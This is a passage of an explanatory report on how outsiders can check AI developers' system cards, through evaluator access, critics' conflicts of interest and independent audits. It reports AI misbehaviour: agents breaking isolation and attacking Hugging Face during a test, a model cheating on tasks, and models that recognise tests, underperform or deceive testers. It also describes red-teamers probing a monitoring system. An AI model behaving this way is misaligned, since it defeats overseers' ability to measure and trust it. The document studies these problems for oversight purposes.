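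Full records can also leave the evaluator with a lot of work. In OpenAI's comparison of Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 internal coding tasks, the main doubt was how many severe cases the automated monitor had missed. An evaluator with all the transcripts could review Astra's 34 severe flags in a few days, but finding missed cases would take longer. If the monitor caught only half of the severe cases, another 34 would be among the roughly 54,000 tasks without a severe flag. An evaluator who checked 1,000 of those tasks at random would have a 53 percent chance of finding none. A 95 percent chance of finding at least one would require checking about 4,600, which at five minutes each would take more than nine working weeks. An evaluator would probably use another model to pick out suspicious transcripts first, and would then need to know what that model misses.

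### Access levels and the EU Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice asks developers who sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Under the Code, "appropriate" may mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative, but the Code doesn't specify what access each one requires. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access to fill this gap. The last column of the table applies their levels to system cards, which they don't do themselves.

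| Level | Access to the model | Information | Claims it helps to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "best practice" | Queries, chain of thought, earlier snapshots, a helpful-only version, filters on or off | System prompt, topics in the training data, assertions about internal tests, design and performance of the filters | Capability scores; whether a refusal comes from the model or a filter |
| AL2, "state of the art" | Also fine-tuning, word probabilities, control of sampling, the filters' responses | Also detailed methods of internal tests, settings used in deployment | How often rare behaviour occurs; whether a low score hides an ability |
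| AL3, "more innovative" | Also activations, gradients, custom training objectives, direct access to the filters | Also full internal reports and transcripts, a breakdown of the training data, filter thresholds | Whether the card reports internal results fairly; contamination; deliberate underperformance |

The first two levels require at least 20 business days and the third requires more. Under the Code, at least 20 is appropriate for most of the serious risks it covers. Charnock and colleagues found no sign that any leading developer had ever given evaluators more than 20 business days, and evaluators often had much less. Apollo Research and UK AISI, for example, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Developers therefore usually gave evaluators less time than what Charnock and colleagues call the minimum under the Code.

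Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 "clearly within reach" and point to precedents for parts of it. OpenAI and Anthropic have given UK AISI and its American counterpart several versions of their filters, along with details of how the filters work, their known weaknesses and the scores they assign. A private evaluator may not get the same access as these government bodies. Charnock and colleagues also stress that the Code is open to interpretation, that they worked from public information, and that meeting a level may not be enough to comply, so a developer that gave AL1 access could not cite their paper as proof of compliance.

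Regulators may get more access than any evaluator has now. Draft rules for enforcing the EU's AI Act would let the European Commission examine model weights and the computers that host them, and would give it every level of access that a developer gives its own employees, according to a comment on the draft by the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group. The Act itself mentions only access through programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The institute welcomed the draft partly because it would leave less room for long legal disputes over what the Commission may see.

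### How pre-release testing works now

The AI Evaluator Forum, whose members include SecureBio, published a standard called AEF-1 in 2025 that sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, AEF-1 requires enough technical access "to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated" and recommends giving evaluators information on the system prompt, the training process, internal test results and known vulnerabilities. It also recommends fine-tuning access when customers will be able to fine-tune the model. Charnock and colleagues find that neither AEF-1 nor the Code specifies when each form of access is necessary.

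SecureBio helped develop the standard and has published an explanation of how it applies the standard. It asks for snapshots as close as possible to the version customers will use, and for versions without filters or safety training. It controls its methods and conclusions and discloses who paid for the work. Developers see its reports in advance and can identify confidential business information, but they cannot remove unfavourable findings. SecureBio also publishes which configurations it used, how long it had access to them, and whether more access would probably have changed its judgement.

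Readers gain most from that last commitment, because without a description of the testers' access they can't tell a thorough test that found nothing from a hurried one. *Audit Cards* found that reports rarely included such a description. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, which covered six weekdays, including Good Friday and Easter Monday. It ran four question-and-answer tests and two sets of practical tasks, and three of its scientists spent about 22 hours in conversation with the model. SecureBio states that it didn't systematically assess whether a determined user could get around the safeguards, and is therefore uncertain whether they would hold. OpenAI could cite the report to support statements about GPT-5.5's knowledge of biology, but not to support a claim that its safeguards resist attack.

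A longer window lets an evaluator start earlier, but Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer may keep changing a model during the 20 business days before release, so early tests may be run on something that differs from the final product. An evaluator could still start early and repeat its main tests on the released model, if the developer lets it keep access with the safeguards off.

Evaluators also depend on the developer to tell them which snapshot they have. SecureBio received several snapshots of GPT-5.6 Sol and reported results for one that "was stated to be the representative launch candidate". Its published results give two different scores for GPT-5.5 on World-Class Bio, a test of rare specialist knowledge. In April it measured 53.2 percent for a pre-release snapshot. In June it reported 68 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and described this as about nine points higher than GPT-5.5,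 which implies a score of about 59 percent for the older model. A later snapshot or different settings could account for the six-point difference, which is two-thirds the size of the reported improvement between the two models, but SecureBio's June summary doesn't explain it.

Developers have reason to be cautious about giving deeper access. Researchers have used a model's word probabilities to work out details of its architecture, and an evaluator that knows exactly where a filter fails holds information attackers would want. An evaluator that works for several companies could also unintentionally pass one company's methods to another. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks with measures common in other industries, such as temporary accounts, activity logs and supervised reading rooms. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box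 GPAI Evaluations*, likewise argue for controlled access to the inside of models, protected by several layers of defence against insiders and hackers. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, has proposed common access tiers and a matrix that matches each kind of access with the risks it creates. Google supported that project, which suggests that at least one large developer takes the idea seriously, though a developer also has an interest in how the tiers are defined.

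The disagreement is partly about what outside testing is for. The industry's Frontier Model Forum says that, "in appropriate contexts", third-party assessments can confirm a company's claims, add independent methods and supply missing expertise. Assessors can supply expertise with little more than good questions and a working model, but to confirm a claim they need the evidence it was based on, which for many statements in a system card means internal records.

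### Researchers without a contract

Everything described so far depends on an agreement with the developer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which deals with reviewers working inside companies, recommends that such an agreement cover the evaluator's access, information handling, independence and legal protection. An academic with an ordinary account has no such agreement. They may breach the terms of use just by trying to make a model misbehave, and the developer can close the account or threaten to sue.

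Security researchers faced the same problem with ordinary software. Many companies responded by publishing rules for good-faith testing and promising not to take legal action against anyone who followed them, a promise known as a safe harbour. At a 2024 workshop summarised in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, keynote speaker Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence objected that AI companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", and speakers called for similar legal protection for people who test AI.

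The most developed proposal is *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), by specialists in software security, machine learning, law and policy. They want standard forms for reporting flaws in AI systems and rules of engagement for researchers. They also want developers to run broad disclosure programmes with a legal safe harbour. Because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, they want shared infrastructure to pass each report to everyone affected by the flaw.

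A safe harbour would make testing the released product safer for researchers, but would not let them see anything new. It would help most with claims that a single counterexample can disprove, such as a statement that the safeguards block a certain kind of request. A protected researcher who got around the safeguards could publish the result, and anyone with an account could try to repeat it. It would not have helped anyone check Mythos 5's scores or OpenAI's internal coding comparison.

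Such researchers face another difficulty with Astra. OpenAI says in its safety overview that it has trained the model so that it can be made more cautious with users flagged as potentially high risk. This is sensible, but a researcher who spends a week sending dangerous biology questions behaves much like the people OpenAI wants to flag. A flagged researcher will measure a more cautious model than most customers use, and may report that the safeguards are stronger than they are for most customers.

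The developer decides who gets access to anything beyond the public product. It chose the vetted partners who could use Mythos 5, and it can usually decide whether to invite them back. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) argues that independence depends on these arrangements as well as on the evaluator's character. It examines who controls model access, computing power and funding, on what terms and for how long, and whether participants can publish, replicate and continue the work afterwards. In a joint exercise on testing AI agents, it found that Kenya's access came through the exercise itself and that the public record didn't give the duration of that access or any renewal terms. The paper recommends written, multi-year terms and direct access for each participant.

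Continued access would also help readers of a system card, because an evaluator that loses access to the model at launch can't answer a critic who questions its result, or check whether a correction like the one OpenAI made to Astra's HealthBench scores affects its own tests.

### An investigation after the fact

Evaluators can also learn from events that a developer did not plan as a test. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The next month, METR published an investigation of the agents' behaviour and reasoning. METR reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

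No customer could have found those numbers by using OpenAI's products, but a second investigator with the same records could confirm them by counting again. METR was more tentative about why the agents did it. It said they seemed to attack mainly to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. That is an interpretation of what the agents wrote and did, and two careful people could disagree about it. An investigation of one incident also can't show how often models would behave this way elsewhere, which a reader would need to know to judge a general claim about alignment in a system card.

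### Problems that bind the developer too

Access to everything the developer has would not settle questions that the developer's own staff can't answer. OpenAI's staff can find out how many questions are in the company's hallucination test, so a reader who doesn't know the number lacks only access. But OpenAI has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so a reader who wants to know whether GPT-5.3-Codex had it would need better measurement methods as well as access.

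METR ran into such a gap in June 2026 when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. The model sometimes cheated, and METR's estimate depended on how it scored those attempts:

| Estimate | In 40-hour working weeks |
|---|---|
| 11.3 hours | Just over a quarter of a week |
| About 71 hours | Nearly two weeks |
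| More than 270 hours | Nearly seven weeks or more |

Better access helps an evaluator notice cheating, because the evaluator can read how the model got its answer, but it doesn't settle how to score a cheated attempt. The evaluator could count it as a failure, since the model didn't do the task as intended, or as a success, if it thinks the model might have managed honestly. It could also leave the attempt out and rely on the rest, which may be easier or harder than average. Each choice measures something slightly different about the model. METR did not treat its estimates as robust, and OpenAI would have had to make the same choice with the same transcripts. A system card that printed only one of the three estimates would be accurate but badly misleading, because the highest is about 24 times the lowest.

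Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, affects everyone who tests models. Apollo Research raised this as a concern about the low deception rates it measured in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For similar reasons, Apollo later declined to treat Astra's low misbehaviour rates as strong evidence.

Evaluation awareness can make a clean test record much weaker evidence of good behaviour. Suppose, for illustration, that a model misbehaves in 5 percent of tasks it does not recognise as tests and never in those it does. If it never recognises tests, the chance that it gets through 100 of them without misbehaving is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6 percent, so a clean record would be strong evidence that the model does not misbehave at that rate. If it recognises nine tests in ten, it will misbehave in only 0.5 percent of them, and the chance of a clean record rises to 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 61 percent. To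 interpret a clean record, a tester must therefore know how often the model recognised the tests, and the chain of thought shows this only when the model writes its suspicions down.

Deeper access could reduce this uncertainty. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a developer's full test reports and transcripts could help an evaluator distinguish genuinely good behaviour from good behaviour caused by evaluation awareness. They add that access to activations may help identify a model that is deliberately doing badly. But developers already have all of this for their own models, and Anthropic and OpenAI still describe evaluation awareness as a source of doubt. An outsider with the same material could check the developer's work and perhaps improve on it, but could not remove the doubt.

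Even a model that never suspects a test can fail in ways that testers haven't seen, as OpenAI acknowledges in the caveat it added to the Astra card. If a model fails in none of *n* independent trials, its true failure rate could still, at 95 percent confidence, be as high as about

3 / *n*.

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent, or 3,000 failures in a million tasks. An evaluator with more time and computing power can lower that limit by running more trials. But the limit is valid only if the trials resemble the tasks customers will bring, and nobody can randomly sample uses that don't exist yet. OpenAI has records from its earlier products, which outsiders usually lack, but both have to guess what people will do with a more capable product.

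## The funding, motives and independence of critics

Almost no reader of a system card will have the access that SecureBio and METR had to GPT-5.6 Sol, so other readers have to decide how far to believe those who did. People who dislike an evaluator's or critic's findings often argue about that person's or group's funding, friends and shareholdings instead of the findings.

### The argument from motive

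The case for discounting a critic has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The critic has money or personal ties at stake.
2. Such stakes bias people's judgement.
3. The reader cannot check the critic's claim directly.
4. So the claim deserves less weight than it would coming from someone with nothing at stake.

The first premise is often true, because many of the people who know enough to judge a system card have worked for a developer, taken money from one or competed with one.

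The second also has good support. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) cite research showing that such incentives systematically push financial auditors' findings in management's favour. They give the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. But readers can't tell from a general tendency among auditors whether a particular auditor gave in to it.

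The argument depends mostly on the third premise. If readers can check a claim for themselves, the conclusion doesn't follow, even if the first two premises are true. For example, a reader can confirm a mistake in addition without knowing who funds the person who pointed it out.

When readers can't check, they need to know which way the stake pulls. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader thinks it equally likely that a card does or doesn't hide a serious fault, and that one of three sources then examines it:

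| Source | Reports a fault if there is one | Reports a fault if there is none | Reader's belief in a fault after a report of one | Reader's belief in a fault after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no stake | 80% | 5% | 94% | 17% |
| Gains from alarm | 90% | 45% | 67% | 15% |
| Wants to stay on good terms with the developer | 50% | 1% | 98% | 34% |

Knowing that a critic is biased doesn't help readers much unless they also know the direction of the bias. If a critic benefits from alarm, their accusations are much less convincing, but the bias hardly affects the value of a report in which they find no problems. A critic who wants to stay on good terms with the developer is less convincing when they report no problems and more convincing when they make an accusation. If readers can see the fault in the card themselves, they should be close to certain of it whoever pointed it out.

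### Three critics

A critic paid by a rival developer might quote two passages from a system card that contradict each other. The rival's money may explain why the critic went looking, but any reader can find both passages in the card. A hostile critic might leave out a third passage that reconciles the two, but the developer would then have good reason to point to it, and readers could check that as well. Readers could also check the objection thezvi made to Anthropic's "clarification" of its biological and chemical threshold, so his income has no bearing on whether he was right.

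The same applies to results that anyone can reproduce, such as Epoch AI's check of developers' GPQA scores. According to Epoch AI's *Support us*, most of its funding comes from grants and donations, but it also has paid contracts with large AI companies, including Google. It also worked with OpenAI to create a mathematics benchmark. Google's and OpenAI's models both did well in the comparison. Because the GPQA questions are public, a suspicious reader can rerun the test on any of those models still on sale. If the questions were secret, Epoch AI's ties to the two companies would be a reason to doubt the results.

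When an evaluator reports a result from private tests on an unreleased model, readers can't check it, so the evaluator's interests matter. METR (2026) stated at the top of its report on GPT-5.6 Sol that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text. This doesn't show that OpenAI changed the text, and the approved version includes an awkward finding, that the estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated the model's cheating. But readers see only the approved version, so they can't tell whether METR would otherwise have written something harsher.

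Epoch AI faced a similar problem over FrontierMath, an advanced mathematics benchmark. TechCrunch's *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025) reported complaints in January 2025 that the organisation had waited too long to disclose OpenAI's funding. By then, OpenAI had announced a score on the benchmark for its o3 model. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, wrote that in his personal opinion the score was genuine and OpenAI had no incentive to lie about its internal results, but that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for the score until it had finished its own evaluation. His remark about incentives is also an argument from motive, this time in a developer's favour, and he was right not to treat it as a substitute for a test.

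The last critic makes only accurate statements but examines only one company. Suppose three developers each publish a card with 20 faults. The critic's donors dislike one of the developers, so the critic reads only that developer's card and finds ten of its faults. The public record then shows ten faults for that developer and none for its rivals. All ten are real, and the developer should correct them. But a reader would be wrong to conclude that this developer writes the worst cards, because the donors' preferences determined which card the critic read.

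Funding can make a critic's disclosure selective, because it affects which faults the critic finds but not whether they exist. Readers can judge the claim "OpenAI doesn't give the number of test items" on its own, but to judge "OpenAI is less open than its rivals", someone must have read the rivals' cards too. Simula's researchers compared Anthropic's card with cards from OpenAI and Google, so they could say that several of its faults were common across the industry. Funding can also affect which parts of a single card a critic examines. A group with a grant to study biological weapons will probably read the section on biology closely and skip the one on fairness.

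### What evaluators disclose about themselves

METR has been unusually frank about its ties to AI companies. It said, in a disclosure quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, that working with non-public models and using companies' products without paying for all the computing gave it an incentive to keep "a cordial relationship with AI companies". It works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. METR also disclosed that some people directly involved in the evaluation had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies.

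METR takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations made or directed by employees of the leading ones. Its donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and UK AISI. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. It says it tries to reduce conflicts of interest and, when it assesses a company, discloses any that remain.

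SecureBio takes money from companies to cover the cost of some assessments, and says so in its reports. It says that it never accepts funding that depends on the results and that no developer has financial or organisational control over its work. When it can publish its findings, it issues its own report or statement alongside the developer's so that nobody takes the findings out of context.

Apollo Research generally charges the market rate for evaluations. It argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should be fairly paid, as they are in established industries. It refuses payment that depends on an evaluation's outcome, and it won't take other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Anyone at Apollo with a financial interest in a company has to stay out of that company's evaluation.

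A rule against outcome-based pay stops a developer from buying a particular verdict, but an evaluator may still worry that a harsh report will lose it the next contract. METR, which charges nothing, has the same worry about access, because a developer can stop inviting it. An evaluator's income from developers is therefore a poor measure of how much it depends on them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power", and the very short testing periods that evaluators accept suggest he is right.

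An evaluator's published work is better evidence of its independence. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this. METR's *Updates* also records that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. METR had reason to stay on good terms with both companies and criticised them anyway, which makes the criticism more believable.

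However, METR also has an opposing motive. METR says on its website that humanity could lose control of AI systems more capable than people. Someone who thinks that danger is exaggerated could say that METR's staff and donors expect to find it, and so count METR among the sources that gain from alarm. No outsider can measure which motive is stronger. Readers of METR's review of Anthropic's report don't entirely need to, because they can compare METR's objections with the argument Anthropic published. But METR also used material that Anthropic shared privately, and readers must rely on METR for anything that depends on that material.

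### Donors, shares and rival products

The suspicion about METR's mission extends to much of the philanthropy behind AI safety research. The charge is that donors who fear a catastrophe pay for evidence that one is coming. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. With this money, METR depends less on developers and more on people who are worried about AI.

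The charge is plausible, but it mostly concerns which risks get studied. Donors can have a group test for loss of control rather than bias in hiring, for example, without influencing the result of any test. They have more influence when the result is a judgement, such as whether a developer's argument is adequate. It would also be unfair to assume that critics were funded before they came to fear AI, since people who already fear it are likely to look for donors who share that fear.

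Some critics also suspect funders of favouring particular companies. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the organisation now called Coefficient Giving, which funds a good deal of AI safety work, has disclosed that his wife is the president and a co-founder of Anthropic. A group seeking Coefficient Giving's money might therefore be tempted to go easier on Anthropic than on OpenAI. Coefficient Giving forbids its staff to trade shares in companies on a restricted list or to trade on confidential information. These rules address personal profit but can't address family ties or a founder's loyalties.

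Share ownership is harder to avoid in this field than in most. Koivula and Tlaie note that some assessors will probably come from AI companies, and that former employees usually can't sell their shares for some time. Former OpenAI employees who still own OpenAI shares may lose money if their criticism damages the company, which is a reason to believe the criticism. If they had moved to Anthropic and owned its shares instead, they might profit from the same criticism. A critic who discloses only that they "hold equity in an AI company" leaves out which company it is, the fact readers most need.

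Commercial interests can encourage both alarm about AI and dismissal of its risks. Evaluators who charge for their work can expect more business when people are worried. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who dismisses fears that AI will wipe out humanity, left Meta to found a company that works on an alternative to large language models. His company benefits if investors conclude that today's chatbots are neither very dangerous nor very promising. He may well believe what he says, and he held these views long before he founded the company. His stake is still a reason to ask for his evidence, just as the need to renew a grant is a reason to ask a safety group for its evidence.

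*The Leaderboard Illusion* was right about private testing on Chatbot Arena, although many of its authors work for Cohere, which has a commercial stake in the subject. Readers didn't have to rely on the paper for this, because Arena confirmed the practice. Cohere's stake matters more when the paper discusses how much Meta gained, because readers can't check that.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

The most serious dispute over critics' funding began in August 2025, when OpenAI served subpoenas on the advocacy group Encode and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that Calvin made this public in October and accused OpenAI of legal intimidation. The Midas Project, which later accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework with GPT-5.3-Codex, received a nearly identical subpoena. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said OpenAI had asked for all of the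 group's communications with journalists, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

At least seven nonprofits said they had received such demands. A digest of the coverage, Particle News' *OpenAI's subpoenas draw backlash from nonprofits in Musk lawsuit*, says OpenAI asked for information about donors and for all communications that mentioned Elon Musk, Meta or its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Musk, who owns a rival AI company, was suing OpenAI at the time.

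OpenAI defended the subpoenas as an ordinary part of that lawsuit. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, said Encode had taken Musk's side in the case and OpenAI wanted to find out about conflicts of interest and ties to competitors, The Decoder reported. He also said it was standard procedure for a sheriff to deliver a subpoena. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, accused the groups of dodging the question of "who is really funding them" and said OpenAI also wanted to know whether their backers held equity, according to The Decoder.

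Encode and the Midas Project denied taking money from Musk. Johnston said that the Midas Project had never spoken to Musk and would have told OpenAI so if asked. According to *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*, he pointed out that the group had also criticised Musk's company, xAI, and had said that xAI made OpenAI look "saintly in comparison". This answer is better than a plain denial because readers can check what the group has published about xAI. In a statement reproduced by thezvi in *OpenAI #15*, Calvin said that Encode had only three full-time employees and that the episode was the most stressful of his career. He also wrote that some of OpenAI's safety research deserved praise.

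OpenAI had some reason to ask about Encode's funding, since Encode had filed a brief in the lawsuit. It had much less reason to ask about the other six groups, which according to Particle News had no part in the case. Asking who funds a group does not show that a rival does, and O'Leary herself presented the matter as an open question.

Even if Musk had funded all of the Midas Project's work, its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex would still depend on the wording of OpenAI's safety framework, which anyone can read. Such funding would explain why the group chose to study that company's framework. It would also be a reason for caution about the group's view of the model's autonomy, which readers can't test. But readers can't test OpenAI's denial either, and OpenAI had its own motive because it had a product to launch.

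The subpoenas may also affect which faults outsiders find in future. According to *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*, Johnston said that insurers had refused to cover the Midas Project because of the news coverage. If criticising one developer leads to legal bills and lost insurance, and criticising its rivals doesn't, small groups will tend to criticise the rivals instead. Readers would then hear less about the first developer's faults, however many it had. This would happen even if Kwon is right that the company was only gathering facts.

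### The developer's stake in its own card

Nobody has a larger stake in a system card than the developer, which earns money from a model only by releasing it and uses the card to make its public case for release. Employees who assess the model's risks may own shares that would lose value if they advised against a launch. Readers also can't check many of the most important claims, such as OpenAI's comparison of Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on internal coding tasks. All three concerns apply more strongly to developers than to most critics.

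Anyone who discounts METR's findings because METR gets free computing should therefore discount OpenAI's own findings more. O'Leary's demand to know who funds the critics and what their backers own is reasonable. A critic could just as reasonably ask which OpenAI employees judged Astra fit for release and how many shares they have.

But a developer wants customers to think its model is powerful as well as safe. When OpenAI placed Astra at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, it accepted restrictions on the product but also publicized how capable the model was. An admission that a model has dangerous abilities is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because it can also serve as advertising. OpenAI's admission that Astra had become harder to monitor is more persuasive, since it is hard to see how that would help sell the model. The same is true of Anthropic's decision to raise its estimate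 of catastrophic risk from "very low" to "low".

The developer's motives, like a critic's, stop mattering once readers can check the claim, as they can with a GPQA score.

### Conflict policies and pooled funding

The simplest remedy is for evaluators to publish their conflicts of interest, as METR does. Readers who learn of a conflict in time can take it into account, although disclosure doesn't remove it. People who read about FrontierMath before Epoch AI disclosed OpenAI's funding could not do this. Disclosure also has to cover the relationships that matter. When Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture announced an evaluation partnership in September 2026, neither company mentioned in its press release that Accenture also promotes Anthropic's products to businesses, according to NPR.

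Koivula and Tlaie want to change who pays assessors. Under their plan, the leading AI companies would contribute to a common fund, for example 0.05 percent of what each invests in equipment and buildings for general-purpose AI. They estimated in 2025 that this would come to between $10 million and $50 million, roughly what large American companies pay their auditors. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society, and the fund would choose and pay the assessors. Assessors would have to move on from a company after a set period. They would have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

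This would stop a developer from rewarding a lenient assessor with another contract. But the money would still come from AI companies, which share an interest in undemanding standards even though they compete. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, should start the fund. Whether the arrangement worked would depend largely on how independent the nonprofit was in practice.

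Pooled funding also wouldn't remove the incentive that METR describes. METR takes no money from developers but still has a reason to be cordial, because it needs access to their models. Koivula and Tlaie say that assessors must have sufficient access, but a fund that pays for assessments can't make a developer grant it. Kokotajlo proposes a law that would require outside evaluation and specify how thorough it must be.

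A different objection is that there are too few experts to separate evaluators from developers completely. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, who assessed nuclear safety before he worked on AI, said people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies. A strict ban on former employees, friends and shareholders might leave nobody who understood the model well enough to find its faults. METR says its conflict policy balances "required skills and potential bias", which concedes that complete separation is impractical. Anka Reuel of Stanford replied that academics, government agencies and civil society groups can evaluate models too. Including them would enlarge the pool, though a government may want its own country's companies to succeed.

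Readers may not need a fully independent source if they can find two whose interests conflict. Using the same invented numbers, suppose a critic who gains from alarm and an evaluator who wants to stay on good terms with the developer examine the same card separately. If both report a fault, the reader's belief in it should rise to 99 percent, and if neither does, it should fall to 8 percent. With a single source that had no stake, the figures would be 94 and 17 percent, so the two biased sources are more informative when they agree. If only the critic reports a fault, the reader's belief is back at about 50 percent.

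These figures are correct only if the two sources make their mistakes independently. That is a strong assumption in such a small field, where one evaluator, UK AISI, also donates to another, METR.

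## Whether independent audits can stand in for the reader's own check

Readers of system cards could in principle rely on a competent outsider to examine the developer's records and publish an opinion. Shareholders already rely on audits in this way. They almost never see a company's invoices, so they depend on an accountant who has seen them and signs an opinion on the accounts.

Here, an audit means a check of a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard, by an outside party with access to non-public material. Two other kinds of work are often called audits. One is a document review, such as when Simula's researchers read what Anthropic had published in June 2026 and compared it with other cards. The other is an evaluation, such as SecureBio's tests of non-public versions of GPT-5.6 Sol, which measured what the model could do but didn't check whether OpenAI had followed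 its own rules. An auditor may also run evaluations, or rerun the developer's, but then gives an opinion on whether the company did what it claimed or what the standard requires.

### The proposal for frontier AI auditing

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues set out the most detailed plan for independent audits in *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026). They argue that publication alone can't settle a developer's safety claims, because much of the relevant material should stay confidential and much of the rest takes an expert to interpret. They also think outsiders are right to distrust companies that check their own work.

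They expect public information to become less useful over time. Developers may use some dangerous models only in-house, where customers can't test them, and may publish less about their safeguards because criminals can read system cards. Systems made of several interacting models will be harder to understand from their final answers, and more capable models may deceive testers or underperform on purpose. In-house use and reduced disclosure are good reasons to give an auditor inside access. Complex systems and deceptive models would be a problem for auditors too, though a smaller one than for customers.

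Some of the paper's many co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, organisations that stand to gain work and influence if auditing spreads. According to the paper, co-authors don't necessarily endorse every claim. Readers can judge most of the argument without trusting them, because it rests on how companies are organised and on the record of other industries.

Its most useful idea is what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error, in which an auditor is right about the thing examined and wrong about the company. They describe four ways this happens:

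- The auditor examines the flagship product while the company runs a riskier model elsewhere, such as an internal one with broader permissions.
- The company changes a filter, a tool or an instruction after the audit. Anthropic replaced Fable 5's hidden limit on AI development two days after release, so an audit finished on launch day would have described safeguards that no longer existed.
- Each part is safe when tested alone, but the assembled system isn't. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still carry it out as a chain of small tasks.
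- The public product is well defended, but the computers that store the weights are not. A thief who takes the weights leaves the product's filters behind.

The paper concludes that auditors should assess the whole company, which requires much more than access to a model. Auditors would need versions of the model without safeguards, as well as its weights and activations where checking a claim requires them. They would also need incident reports, internal risk assessments, meeting minutes, decision logs and interviews with staff. At the higher levels of audit, they would track the company's use of computing power to find out whether it had trained a large model without telling them. Tests would run where the developer couldn't observe them and learn the questions.

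If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to assume the worst, as financial auditing standards already allow. Readers of a system card can rarely do the same, because they don't know which results exist. An auditor who asks for a test log and doesn't get it knows that something is missing.

### What each assurance level would let a reader conclude

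Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), based on how confident an auditor is and what the auditor had to assume. They call their cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Typical length and cost | What a clean opinion would tell a reader | What the reader must still assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Standard tests found no dangerous ability in one system, and its documents show no glaring gaps | That what the company told the auditor is largely true |
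| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | In the areas sampled, the company ran its tests as described, didn't cherry-pick the results and followed its release procedure | That the sample is representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3, high | Years; several million dollars a year | The company has made no material misstatement and hidden no major training run | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
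| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The company is complying, even if it has the means and the will to cheat | That nobody has found a completely new way around the checks |

The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most to readers worried about selective disclosure. An AAL-1 auditor largely trusts the company's account of its testing, so it would probably miss the seven unpublished tests in the earlier example of a developer that ran ten and published three passes. An AAL-2 auditor sees samples of the testing logs and reruns some of the internal tests, so it has a fair chance of finding them. It could also rerun part of OpenAI's comparison of Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, which no customer can do.

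At every level, an auditor can confirm that a release complied with the developer's own threshold, but can't prove that the threshold was appropriate. An auditor could also judge the company against a law or an industry standard, but a reader could then dispute that law or standard.

Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026, AAL-1 was the highest level anyone had reached. Brundage and colleagues counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first examples, but acknowledged that some professions wouldn't call such work an audit. They thought AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-2026 with enough investment, AAL-3 possibly in early 2027 and AAL-4 possibly in late 2027.

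They also say that a very sceptical party, who believes the company would cheat whenever it could, would still not rely on an AAL-3 audit when the stakes are very high. So by their account, only an AAL-4 audit would conclusively settle the most serious safety claims, and nobody can yet perform one.

### Trusting the auditor instead

An audit doesn't let readers verify a claim. They still have only a text to go on, but now they must trust whoever wrote the opinion as well as, or instead of, whoever wrote the card. Whether this helps depends largely on three things about the auditor:

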